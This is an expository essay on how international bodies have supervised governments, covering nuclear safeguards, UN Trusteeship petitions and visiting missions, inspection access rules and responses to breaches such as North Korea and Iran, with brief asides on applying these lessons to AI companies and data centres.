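Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. Its books should show 110 kg. If the operator finds only 109.2 kg, 0.8 kg is missing, a tenth of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Small differences are normal because no measurement is exact, but they become a serious problem in very large plants. A plant that separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could not rule out a loss of 80 kg by this method alone.

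States must also submit design information, which covers a facility's location, its layout and the route that material takes through it. Inspectors need this to know where to measure and what they should find there. At first a government had to supply it only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into a new plant. In the early 1990s the IAEA's Board asked for it as soon as a government decides to build. Iran announced in 2007 that it would return to the older rule. Under that rule, a government could lawfully build nearly a whole enrichment plant before telling anyone.

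Accurate declarations can still be incomplete. In the 1980s Iraq declared some of its nuclear material and let inspectors check it, while secretly running a weapons programme, partly on the site they were visiting. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement. States that choose to accept it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines, and describe every building on a nuclear site. A government that hides something then has more details to keep consistent.

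A government that files a false report can be caught, as North Korea was in 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Laboratory analysis of samples taken by inspectors showed that the country had separated plutonium several times over a number of years. The inspectors could show that the declaration was wrong because it gave a specific amount and date, and because they had evidence besides the government's own account.

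## Petitions and other outside information

Unlike the inspectors in North Korea, most supervisors have no laboratory results to check against a government's report, and the government decides what the report leaves out. Asking better questions helps only where the supervisor already suspects a problem. To learn about other problems, it needs sources with a different reason to speak, such as a prisoner, a rival party or a neighbouring state. These sources have interests of their own, so the supervisor also needs a way to test what they say.

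### Petitions under the League

The League's Covenant did not mention petitions. The League's Council created the right to send them in January 1923, according to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956). Inhabitants of a mandate had to send their petitions through the state that governed them, which could attach its comments. Foreigners had a more direct route. They could write to the chairman of the Permanent Mandates Commission, who discarded trivial letters and asked the governing state to answer the others.

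In March 1927 Australia told the League's Council that it knew of no obstruction in this system, according to *League Mandates*, a newspaper report on Papers Past. That June the Commission's chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, said that some petitions were not reaching the League. The British government then admitted to one case in its own territories, according to Hansard (1927). Local officials had declined to forward a petition because it concerned a foreign government's conduct before the mandate began, and London ordered them to send it on. Nobody at the League could know how many other petitions officials had failed to forward.

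The Commission also wanted to hear petitioners in person, which it thought useful and perhaps sometimes indispensable. When the idea reached a committee of the League's Assembly, Henri de Jouvenel, the French High Commissioner in Syria, complained that the Commission's methods had already prolonged the war there by three months. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Norwegian delegate, Fridtjof Nansen, called petitions a safety valve and the Commission's only means of getting the information it needed. The League's Council then asked the mandate powers for their views, and all of them objected. In March 1927 the Council left the procedure as it was, and the Commission never heard a petitioner.

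It did receive parliamentary debates, scholarly studies and newspaper articles, which the League's staff collected and chose by how sincere and competent the authors seemed. But the official in charge insisted that such material could never be the sole basis for action.

After the League ended, South Africa refused to forward petitions from South West Africa to the United Nations, so the UN committee for that territory began to accept them directly. In 1956 the International Court of Justice held by eight votes to five that the General Assembly could also let the committee hear petitioners in person. The Court reasoned that a supervisor with no way to test a claim may accept it untested, so hearings served the governing state's interest too. This seems a better argument for hearings than any the League's Council considered, because it gives the accused government a reason to want them.

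### Direct access at the UN

The UN Trusteeship Council debated its procedure in March 1947. According to its *Fifth Meeting* (1947), Mexico's delegate thought that petitions mattered more to the inhabitants of trust territories than any other form of supervision, because the Council could hear from them directly only through petitions. Belgium's delegate suggested that the Council's visiting missions could simply tell petitioners which government office to apply to. China's delegate pointed out that people who could get redress from their government would have no need to petition. New Zealand's delegate worried about weakening the administering authority, whose power "can, at times, be a fragile thing", and wanted the Council to have that authority's views before considering a petition in depth.

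Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1956), anyone, whether or not they lived in a trust territory, could send a petition by letter or telegram straight to the Secretary-General. The UN's staff had to circulate it to the Council's members, even if anonymous, unless it was plainly trivial. Petitioners could also ask to speak to the Council. The administering authority received the petition, had three months to comment on it in writing, and could send an official when the Council examined it.

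### How the Council sorted petitions

A six-member Standing Committee on Petitions handled the letters in one of several ways.

- A "specific" petition asked the Council to act on a request, complaint or grievance. The committee examined it alongside the authority's comments and drafted a resolution for the Council to adopt. The Secretary-General then told the petitioner the result.
- A "general" petition raised a problem that the Council had already considered. Members took it into account when they examined the authority's annual report. They normally treated anonymous letters in the same way.
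- The Council normally refused a petition that challenged a court's judgment or raised a dispute that a court could hear. It could still consider a complaint that a law itself broke the UN Charter or the trusteeship agreement.

The rule on courts kept the Council from becoming a court of appeal, but it also meant that people with a grievance against the administering authority's officials had to take it first to that authority's own judges.

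In its first eighteen sessions, up to 1956, the Council dealt with 2,624 specific petitions and 416 general ones. The table, based on United Nations counts, shows how quickly the balance between the two then changed.

| Years | Specific petitions | General and anonymous petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1954 | 1,668 | 261 |
| 1955–1956 | 956 | 155 |
| 1957–1959 | 1,332 | 11,860 |

Petitions came unevenly. Up to 1956, Somaliland and the French Cameroons each sent just over 700 specific petitions, together more than half the total, while New Guinea sent ten. People in New Guinea probably had more complaints than that. China's delegate had warned in 1947 that in some territories the inhabitants had too little schooling to write a petition in the proper form. The Council could learn something from the petitions it received, but it could not safely take a lack of petitions as a sign that all was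 well.

Political campaigns produced far more communications than the Council could read. Its 1955 mission to the two Togolands received more than 200,000, most of them slogans for or against uniting the territories. The mission passed on fewer than 100 for circulation as petitions and kept the rest for its own information. This was reasonable, since repeated slogans show only that many people hold a view, and a vote is a better way to measure that.

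The roughly 35,000 communications from the French Cameroons that year were harder to dismiss. The visiting mission had declined to accept some that came through political organisations France had dissolved, and had been unable to read others one by one. They reached New York mainly in large packages, and the Council asked Australia and India to go through them. Among the slogans, the two delegations found about 630 specific personal complaints that would otherwise have gone unread. The Council set aside about 125 of these as trivial and treated 506 as petitions.

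### Banned parties and stock replies

From 1955 to 1959 the Council considered 29 requests for a hearing and refused 12. Eleven of the refusals concerned the French Cameroons, where in July 1955 France had banned the Union des Populations du Cameroun, a party that campaigned for independence. Early in 1956 the majority refused to hear three political organisations because the administering authority, the government these groups opposed, had declared them illegal.

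Written petitions from these organisations fared little better. In 1956 the Standing Committee voted 4 to 2 to leave the petitioners out of its resolutions and mention only the French government's comments. The postal service returned many of the UN's letters to the organisations as undeliverable. France then suggested writing to the individuals who had signed the petitions, which would have meant mailing UN letters to known supporters of a banned party. India's delegate supported the idea, and the UN's staff adopted it.

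In December 1957 Britain announced that it would stop commenting on petitions from the banned party's members, and France took the same position. The Charter required the Council to examine petitions "in consultation with" the administering authority, and the Standing Committee acted as if it could do nothing without those comments. It left 82 petitions unexamined at one session in 1958 and 59 in 1959, according to the United Nations. Early in 1960 the administering authorities sent no officials to answer for their territories, and the Council left 295 of the 393 specific petitions on its agenda unexamined. It dropped 95 more because the French Cameroons had become independent.

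The UN's committee on South West Africa was meanwhile examining petitions without any comments from South Africa. The Trusteeship Council could have done the same once its three-month limit for comments had passed.

When the Council did examine a petition, it usually passed a resolution referring the petitioner to what the administering authority had written. People who had complained about an official thus learned, often years later, that the official's superiors disagreed with them. According to United Nations records, the Soviet delegate told the Council in 1961 that the process had become "a mere formality" and supported closing the committee. The Soviet Union had an obvious interest in embarrassing colonial powers, but the description fits the committee's routine. At one session in 1960, for example, the Council disposed of 448 petitions with 80 resolutions.

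Some petitions may have helped in ways the resolutions do not show, because an authority had to look into a complaint to comment on it. According to the United Nations, Hammer De Roburt, the head chief of Nauru, withdrew three petitions about talks on the island's phosphate in 1967 because the talks had resumed, as he had wanted. It is unclear whether the petitions led to the talks resuming. The Council had abolished the Standing Committee in 1962, when only ten petitions were left.

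### Satellite images and tips

The IAEA actively seeks outside information. Its staff buy commercial satellite images, read scientific papers and trade data, and accept intelligence from member states. Early in 1993, after laboratory results had contradicted North Korea's declaration, the staff showed the Board of Governors American satellite photographs of two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste.

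People outside governments can also start an investigation. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including one at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz the following February and saw an enrichment plant under construction. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles, which Iran never explained to the IAEA's satisfaction. The warehouse was part of the long dispute that led to the Board's finding against Iran in June 2025.

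Both tips came from Iran's enemies, but they could still be useful because inspectors could go and look, whereas the Trusteeship Council usually had only the petitioner's word and the authority's. The IAEA has also caught a false tip. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it received documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its experts compared the form, contents and signatures of the letters with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and in March 2003 its director general told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

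This method has its own bias, because governments with large intelligence services supply much of the secret information and can choose which countries to expose. They may also restrict what the IAEA does with it. In 2008 the agency was asking Iran about documents that appeared to describe weapons work, but the states that had supplied them would not let it give Iran copies of many of them. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer evidence it did not have. Satellite images are fairer in this respect because inspectors can show them to the government, but they reveal buildings and vehicles and little of what happens indoors.

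### What informants need

The Trusteeship Council gave petitioners very little protection. Under its rules, the local authority received a copy of any petition handed to a visiting mission, as France had asked in 1947. When many people complained about the same incident, UN staff combined their letters into one document, listed who had written them, when and where, and sent it to the government the petitioners were complaining about. Petitioners could write anonymously, but the Council would then normally treat the letter as general information and not investigate the case.

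Later treaties give complainants and informants more protection. Under the complaints procedure of the convention on discrimination against women, the committee may give a complainant's name to the government only if the complainant agrees. Governments that accept inspections under the 2002 protocol to the Convention against Torture may not punish anyone for giving the inspectors information, "whether true or false". Without those last words, a government could call a complaint slander and prosecute its author in its own courts. Such a promise gives little protection unless the supervisor keeps in touch with informants and treats any punishment of them as a breach in itself.

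How much a supervisor must reveal to the government depends on the complaint. A person who wants release from prison or the return of land must eventually be named, because the government cannot grant either without knowing who is asking. Someone who reports a hidden building, or an engineer who reports a concealed project at an AI company, need not be named if inspectors can confirm the report and present only their own findings. Inspectors must still be careful with details that only a few people could have known, because these could identify the informant.

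## Inspection visits

Inspectors can check what an informant tells them only if someone lets them in. The League of Nations never sent its Permanent Mandates Commission to visit a mandate. The UN Trusteeship Council sent visitors to its territories, but Article 87 of the UN Charter allowed visits only at "times agreed upon with the administering authority", so the government being inspected had a say in when they happened. States have since agreed to stricter rules that require a government to admit inspectors even when it doesn't want to.

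### A visiting mission from start to finish

At its first session, in 1947, the Council considered visiting each territory every two years. Some members pointed out that the territories lay in three regions (East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific), so one mission a year could visit them all in three years, at less expense. Elected members also served for three years. According to the United Nations, the Council never wrote this cycle into its rules but followed it with few exceptions.

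Before each mission, the Council's president asked the administering authority what time of year would suit it, and this never caused trouble. The Council rejected one delegate's proposal to give authorities two months' notice and a chance to comment on whether a visit was advisable. Authorities could therefore influence the date of a regular visit but had no accepted way to question the need for it.

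The Council then picked four of its member states, two that ran trust territories and two that did not. Each nominated a person, usually from its delegation in New York, and the Council voted on the nominees. During the trip, the mission's members answered only to the Council, at least in theory. In 1967, some governments had still not decided whom to send when the Council approved the next mission. China's delegate objected that members served as individuals and that the Council ought to know whom it was appointing. The Council left the choice to the governments anyway, according to the United Nations.

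An early draft of the rules said that visitors should preferably not be citizens of the state that governed the territory. The Council deleted the sentence because it thought it unnecessary and likely to offend the administering authorities. The deletion mattered on Nauru, which Australia ran on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. British members joined the missions that went there in 1953, 1956, 1962 and 1965, and led two of them.

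Each mission had written terms of reference. Its members had to report on the territory's progress towards self-government and the Charter's other aims, and to look into issues from annual reports, petitions and earlier missions. They also had to receive new petitions and investigate the most serious ones on the spot, in consultation with the local representative of the administering authority. Delegates sometimes proposed adding a list of specific questions, but the majority usually preferred general wording because visitors with a list might neglect whatever was not on it.

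UN staff travelled with the members. Six accompanied the first regular mission to Tanganyika, which stayed from 12 August to 21 September 1948, according to Hansard (1949). Local officials also helped the visitors, so in practice they guided an inspection of their own work. When a mission toured Western Samoa in 1947, its members held public meetings in the main villages, received people privately, and visited hospitals, schools and religious missions, according to a report on Papers Past. People must have spoken differently depending on who was listening. A petition from New Guinea in the late 1960s suggested that the next mission include a woman, so that the territory's women leaders could speak to her freely and apart from the men.

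The stays were short, and their length had little to do with the size of the territory.

| Territory | Year | Days in the territory |
|---|---|---|
| French Cameroons | 1955 | 32 |
| British Cameroons | 1955 | 17 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | 1960 | 30 |
| Nauru | 1962 | 4 |
| New Guinea | 1968 | 43 |

Four days on Nauru, an island of 21 square kilometres, probably allowed a closer look than 32 days in the French Cameroons, which was larger than Germany. The General Assembly asked in 1950 and again in January 1952 for longer stays and fewer territories per trip. A committee of the Council replied that good planning mattered more than the length of a stay, and that visitors could judge a territory better after seeing its neighbours. The Council did lengthen some trips. Its 1952 mission to West Africa took 110 days, twice as long as its 1949 mission there, although members spent part of that time on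 a special report about the Togolands.

After the trip, the members wrote a report on each territory. The Secretary-General sent each report at once to the administering authority and the rest of the Council, and released it to the public two to four weeks later, on a date the mission chose. The first rules had left publication to the Council, but members changed this because it could keep a report secret until the Council had debated it. The Council discussed the report and any written reply from the administering authority together with the authority's next annual report, and then passed a resolution inviting the authority to consider the mission's conclusions carefully.

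### Inquiries by invitation

A three-year cycle of visits is of little use for problems that arise in the first year, so in 1947 the Council debated whether it could also send special inquiries. Some members argued that it could not because no trusteeship agreement provided for them, while others thought it could do anything the agreements did not forbid. The Council settled the matter with a rule that did not mention the agreements. According to the United Nations, the rule allowed special investigations "in agreement with the Administering Authority", which meant that the authority could prevent them.

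The Council sent only one special mission between 1947 and 1966, to Western Samoa in 1947. Samoan chiefs and representatives had petitioned for self-government, and New Zealand, which ran the territory, itself asked the Council to investigate there. The Council planned the visit for that summer, "if agreeable to the New Zealand Government", according to a resolution on Papers Past. A Chilean senator, an American and a Belgian spent 56 days there with an anthropologist from Stanford University.

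In 1954 the General Assembly asked for another special mission, to study whether the British and French parts of Togoland should unite. France refused, and its delegate argued in 1955 that Article 87 of the Charter permitted only periodic visits. But France would accept the study as part of the regular visit due that year. The Council agreed by 11 votes to none, with one abstention, and sent people from Australia, India, Syria and the United States, who spent 16 days in British Togoland and 19 in French Togoland. Their special report reached conclusions about both territories. According to the United Nations, when the Council discussed the report, the French delegation said that France was not an administering authority directly concerned.

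France's legal argument was weak, since the Council's own rules provided for special inquiries and New Zealand had already hosted one. But France didn't need a strong argument, because the same rules allowed it to withhold its agreement. Objecting on a point of law let it refuse without appearing to hide anything.

The Council did the same in Ruanda-Urundi, where violence between Hutu and Tutsi broke out in November 1959. A regular visit to East Africa was due in 1960, so the Council told that year's mission to investigate the causes as well. The mission arrived about four months after the violence began. If the violence had broken out just after the 1957 visit, the Council would have had to wait nearly three years or ask Belgium to admit a special inquiry.

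Governments seem to have welcomed special visitors mainly when they had something to show. In 1958 New Zealand asked for a separate mission to Western Samoa, which went the following year to examine how close the territory was to independence. In 1957 the General Assembly sent a commission to French Togoland, at France's invitation, to look at the territory's new constitution. An invitation could still turn out badly for the host. After the commission reported, the Assembly appointed a commissioner to supervise elections there, as the United Nations recounts. In April 1958 the party France had favoured lost to the nationalists under Sylvanus Olympio, who led the country to independence two years later.

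The United States had more protection from the Council's supervision than the other authorities. It could decide how far that supervision applied in the closed parts of the Pacific Islands, and it tested nuclear weapons there. Near the end of trusteeship, the Council sent a mission to Palau, also at the invitation of the United States. Its two members, from France and Britain, stayed from 10 to 17 April, according to vLex's *Trusteeship Council mission observes conditions in Palau*.

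### Whether visits changed policy

Western Samoa looks like the clearest success. According to the United Nations, the American delegate told the Council that New Zealand's Samoa Amendment Act of 1947 contained most of the visiting mission's substantial recommendations. But New Zealand had asked for the mission, so it was probably already willing to make some changes, and the visitors mainly influenced which ones.

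Britain was less willing in Tanganyika. The members of the 1954 mission proposed a timetable for the territory's political advance and thought it could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. In March 1955 Alan Lennox-Boyd, the British colonial secretary, complained that their report gave "disproportionate emphasis" to the views of the Tanganyika African National Union, a party Julius Nyerere had helped to found the year before (Hansard 1955). Two months later Lennox-Boyd told the Commons that the Trusteeship Council had not endorsed the mission's main political recommendations, including the timetable (Hansard 1955).

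The report did help Nyerere, who flew to New York that March and argued for a timetable before the Council. The visit gave his new party publicity and a respectable argument. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, far sooner than the visitors had suggested. But it is hard to credit them with the change in British policy, because it went well beyond their advice and Britain made the same change across most of Africa at about the same time.

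The best evidence of a visit influencing a government comes from the Pacific Islands. In February and March 1961 a UN mission toured the islands and criticised the lack of progress. According to the Habele Institute's *Memorandum*, this criticism came up at a meeting on the islands' economy chaired by a member of the US National Security Council's staff. In April 1962 President Kennedy set up a task force on the territory. *American Policy in Micronesia*, an article in the *Journal of Pacific History*, traces that decision to miserable conditions in the islands and the progress of self-determination elsewhere, at a time when the UN was becoming more active in ending colonial rule. Kennedy wanted faster development, but also "a new and lasting relationship" between the islands and the United States. Outside criticism probably helped to bring the islanders more money and attention, without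 persuading Washington to give up the islands.

In 1962 Sir Hugh Foot, a former British governor of Cyprus, led a mission to New Guinea and urged Australia to create a parliament of about 100 members, elected by all adults. Two years later the people of Papua and New Guinea elected most of a new 64-member House of Assembly. Australian officials had begun to plan reforms before Foot arrived, so the mission may have sped up the reforms more than it changed the officials' minds. Another member, Delmas Nucker, had until recently governed the Pacific Islands for the United States, where UN visitors had inspected his administration. Former governors like Foot and Nucker knew where to look, but they were judging people who held the kind of job they once had.

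The visits mainly helped people who already wanted change, both in the territories and in the governing state's own offices, by giving them a public official report to quote. The four visitors' advice did not persuade any of these governments to give up something it firmly wanted to keep.

### Four modern rules of access

An administering authority could refuse each special inquiry when it was proposed. Under most modern inspection treaties, a government consents once, when it joins, and must then admit inspectors.

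**Nuclear sites.** IAEA staff carry out routine inspections in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. They go to agreed points in declared facilities to check the quantities of nuclear material the state has reported. They give 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice elsewhere, but they may make some visits without notice. A state cannot refuse a routine inspection, but it can reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the core group of experienced IAEA inspectors working there.

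If a state's information does not satisfy the IAEA, the agency can request a special inspection, which can extend to undeclared places. The inspection needs the state's agreement, although the Board of Governors can declare the matter urgent and demand access. The agency has used this power only twice. Romania's new government invited a special inspection in 1992 to expose secret nuclear work under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

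The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the IAEA drew up after the Gulf War, goes further. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere, although a government that cannot admit them may offer a neighbouring location or another way to resolve their questions. Governments may cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial secrets, a practice known as "managed access". Iran applied the protocol from 2016 to February 2021 without ratifying it.

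**Chemical weapons.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty. Its Executive Council of 41 governments can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members (31) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision. A government's friends would therefore need a very large majority to protect it, whereas six of the twelve votes on the Trusteeship Council could defeat a proposal.

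The treaty's timetable is less strict than this voting rule. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then negotiate the boundary of the area, and need not let them inside until 108 hours after they arrive, about five days in all. During this time it must record the vehicles that leave the site. Once inside, the inspectors may find papers locked away and equipment covered, though the government must try to address their concerns in some other way.

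No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A government that asked for one and found nothing would embarrass itself, and might have to accept an inspection of its own sites in return. Governments have preferred other methods, as in 2024, when Ukraine invited OPCW experts to its territory and laboratories found the riot-control agent CS in samples from a Ukrainian trench. Before the pandemic, OPCW staff carried out about 240 routine inspections of chemical plants in a normal year, none of which required one government to accuse another.

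Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, any of the 29 governments with a vote on Antarctic affairs can appoint its own citizens as observers. They have complete freedom of access, at any time, to every station in Antarctica and to ships and aircraft loading or unloading there. The host is not entitled to notice and cannot refuse them. Governments have used this power since 1963, and the observers' reports become public with the host's comments.

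The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted inspections in Antarctica during the Cold War, when they would not allow anything similar at home. They had few secrets there, and each wanted to be sure that the other was not building a military base. Expense is the main limit on inspections. The Antarctic Treaty has no inspectors of its own, so a government needs a ship or aircraft to send observers, who visit stations on the accessible Antarctic Peninsula more often than those far inland.

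**Prisons and police stations.** The 2002 protocol to the Convention against Torture gives a subcommittee of 25 independent experts the right to visit places where people are detained. A government learns in advance that the experts are coming to the country, but the experts choose which prisons and police stations to enter and need not announce them. They may talk to prisoners in private. A government can object to a visit to a particular place only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as a riot. The report stays confidential unless the government agrees to publish it. If the government refuses to cooperate, however, the UN's Committee against Torture can publish the report or make a public statement.

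| Rule | Notice | Who may refuse | Who inspects | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship Council, regular visit | An agreed date, often months ahead | The administering authority, by not agreeing to a date | Four people nominated by Council members | The full report, within weeks |
| IAEA, routine | A week or 24 hours; sometimes none | Nobody, but the state can reject individual inspectors | IAEA staff | Yearly overall conclusions |
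| IAEA, special | Short, after consultation | The state, though the Board can then demand access | IAEA staff | Usually nothing |
| Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 on a site already under inspection | Nobody on a nuclear site; elsewhere the state may offer an alternative | IAEA staff | Yearly overall conclusions |
| Chemical weapons, challenge | 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 before entry | Only the Executive Council, by 31 votes of 41 | OPCW staff | Nothing automatically; member states receive the report |
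| Antarctica | None | Nobody | Observers appointed by any of 29 governments | The report and the host's comments |
| UN torture prevention | For the country, but not for each place | The state, for a time, at a particular place | Independent experts | The report, if the government agrees or refuses to cooperate |

### The argument over consent

The case for asking a government's permission for each visit is largely practical. Visitors need transport, interpreters and protection, which usually only the host can provide. A government that can refuse visits may also be more willing to join, and it may invite more scrutiny than a treaty could have forced on it, as New Zealand did in Samoa. A body that insists on entering anywhere at any time may end up with few members, most of them with little to hide.

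The UN's later experience with colonies shows how rare visits can become under such a system. Since 1965 its decolonization committee has sent 38 missions to territories that do not govern themselves, according to the United Nations' *C-24 visiting missions*. Only three of those listed took place between 2008 and 2019, and in 2018 the General Assembly asked for at least one a year. Seven of the 38 went to Tokelau, three small atolls ruled by New Zealand, which has welcomed them. Few inspectors will be able to enter a territory as the committee did in 1972, when it made a well-known visit to Portuguese Guinea without Portugal's permission. Three of its members went in at the invitation of the guerrillas fighting Portugal and spent about a week in the areas the guerrillas held.

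Advance consent does not guarantee access. In October 2022 officials in New South Wales refused to let the UN's torture experts into the state's prisons, although in 2017 Australia had ratified the protocol that allows such visits. Officials in Queensland kept them out of some wards. The experts suspended their tour and cancelled it the following February. Governments can also withdraw their consent by leaving a treaty, as Russia did in 2025 when it renounced a European convention that lets a similar committee visit prisons at short notice.

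Still, a state that has consented to visits in advance breaks a commitment if it later refuses one. France had the right to refuse a special mission to Togoland, so the Council had no grounds to object. But Australia publicly broke a promise when its officials turned the torture experts away, and it had to explain itself. That is a good reason to write access into the founding treaty and leave only the conditions of a visit to be settled later, such as which rooms inspectors may enter in a chemical plant or data centre and what the operator may cover up. Refusing a visit should then count as a breach, without anyone having to prove what the inspectors would have found.

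Who starts an inspection seems to matter just as much. The strongest right of entry in the Chemical Weapons Convention has gone unused for almost thirty years because one government has to accuse another to use it. Staff of the OPCW and the IAEA, however, routinely visit hundreds of sites every year. An overseer's own staff should therefore choose most of the sites, some of them at random, so that a visit does not imply suspicion. Inspecting a suspected site as part of the ordinary programme also reveals less about who tipped off the staff.

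## What happens after a breach is found

When a government shuts inspectors out, or inspectors find something it had hidden, the supervisor has to decide how to respond. The options can range from publishing the finding to authorising sanctions, but few bodies have all of them.

| Response | Trusteeship Council | IAEA Board | Montreal Protocol parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding | Yes | Yes, if the Board agrees to release it | Yes |
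| Question the government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw benefits | No | Technical aid | Funding, trade and other treaty rights |
| Refer to a stronger organ | No | UN Security Council | No |
| Authorise sanctions | No | No | No |

Only the Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply. The Trusteeship Council relied on publicity for its influence because it and the General Assembly, to which it reported, could only make recommendations.

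Publicity worked better on some subjects than on others. In the American-run Pacific Islands, it could persuade Washington to spend more on a neglected territory, but not to give up a weapons programme. Criticism by UN visitors in 1961 helped to bring the islands more money and attention. Earlier, in March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini had dropped fallout on inhabited atolls, and in April leaders from the Marshall Islands petitioned the UN to have the tests stopped, or at least made safer. The Council recommended precautions but did not call for a halt, and the United States went on testing there until 1958.

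### North Korea

The IAEA first demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site in 1993, after its laboratory results contradicted North Korea's declaration and American satellites photographed two suspected nuclear waste stores. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, adds that North Korea had tried to disguise them, partly by planting trees. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country really had. North Korea said the buildings were military and refused entry.

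Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, then invoked the special inspection procedure. On 25 February 1993 the Board of Governors backed him and gave North Korea three months to comply. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no penalty.

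North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it was due to take effect, but it admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency only for limited work. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its working reactor, which made it almost impossible to reconstruct how much plutonium earlier fuel could have yielded. The agency's Board cut off all non-medical technical aid on 10 June, and three days later North Korea quit the agency. The aid was evidently worth too little to change its mind. When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war.

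Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that month, and in October the two governments signed a deal. North Korea would freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States would arrange fuel oil and two power reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion. Inspectors would not see the waste stores until the new reactors were well advanced, which Fischer took to mean a wait of at least five years.

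The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea brought no progress on the main questions. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the country with fuel oil stopped deliveries. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

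### Iran

The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, which it suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. The Board put off reporting the breach to the Security Council.

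Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation under a new law. In September the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. The UN sanctions returned on 27 September, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the 2015 deal. In November the Board pressed Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

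A second war began in February 2026. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Board had found North Korea in breach and decided to report it in one day, but with Iran this took fifteen months. The IAEA's statute says that the Board "shall" report a breach but sets no deadline, so the timing depended on politics. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, counts three times that the Board deferred reporting.

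By late 2026 the inspectors knew far less than before the finding. Until the attacks, the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kg, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026 it told its Board that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its material. Its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times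 of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

Iran has a point about safety, and it has reason to object when governments that bombed its sites, or might bomb them again, ask it to open them. But the strikes cannot explain why Iran failed to answer questions that dated from 2019. An American diplomat also pointed out that IAEA inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout the war there, although Ukraine, unlike Iran, wanted them. The IAEA's agreement with Iran apparently had no procedure for returning inspectors after an attack, so the two sides had to improvise one. A new overseer's founding treaty should include such a procedure and say what members will do if one of them attacks an inspected site.

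### How a veto protects the strongest

The Security Council can order sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for them and none of the five permanent members votes against. A permanent member can therefore block any sanctions against itself, and against its friends if it chooses. The United States bombed sites that were subject to IAEA inspection, and it could veto any resolution penalising it. Russia and China let the Council impose sanctions on Iran after 2006, but in September 2026 both voted against even reporting Iran to the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

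The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had foreseen that a veto could block sanctions, and they wrote a rule to prevent it. Under this "snapback" rule, which the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains, a party to the deal could notify the Security Council of a serious breach. Sanctions then returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A single permanent member, which can normally veto new sanctions, could therefore veto continued relief and bring the old sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025, Iran's supporters could not win the vote to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned.

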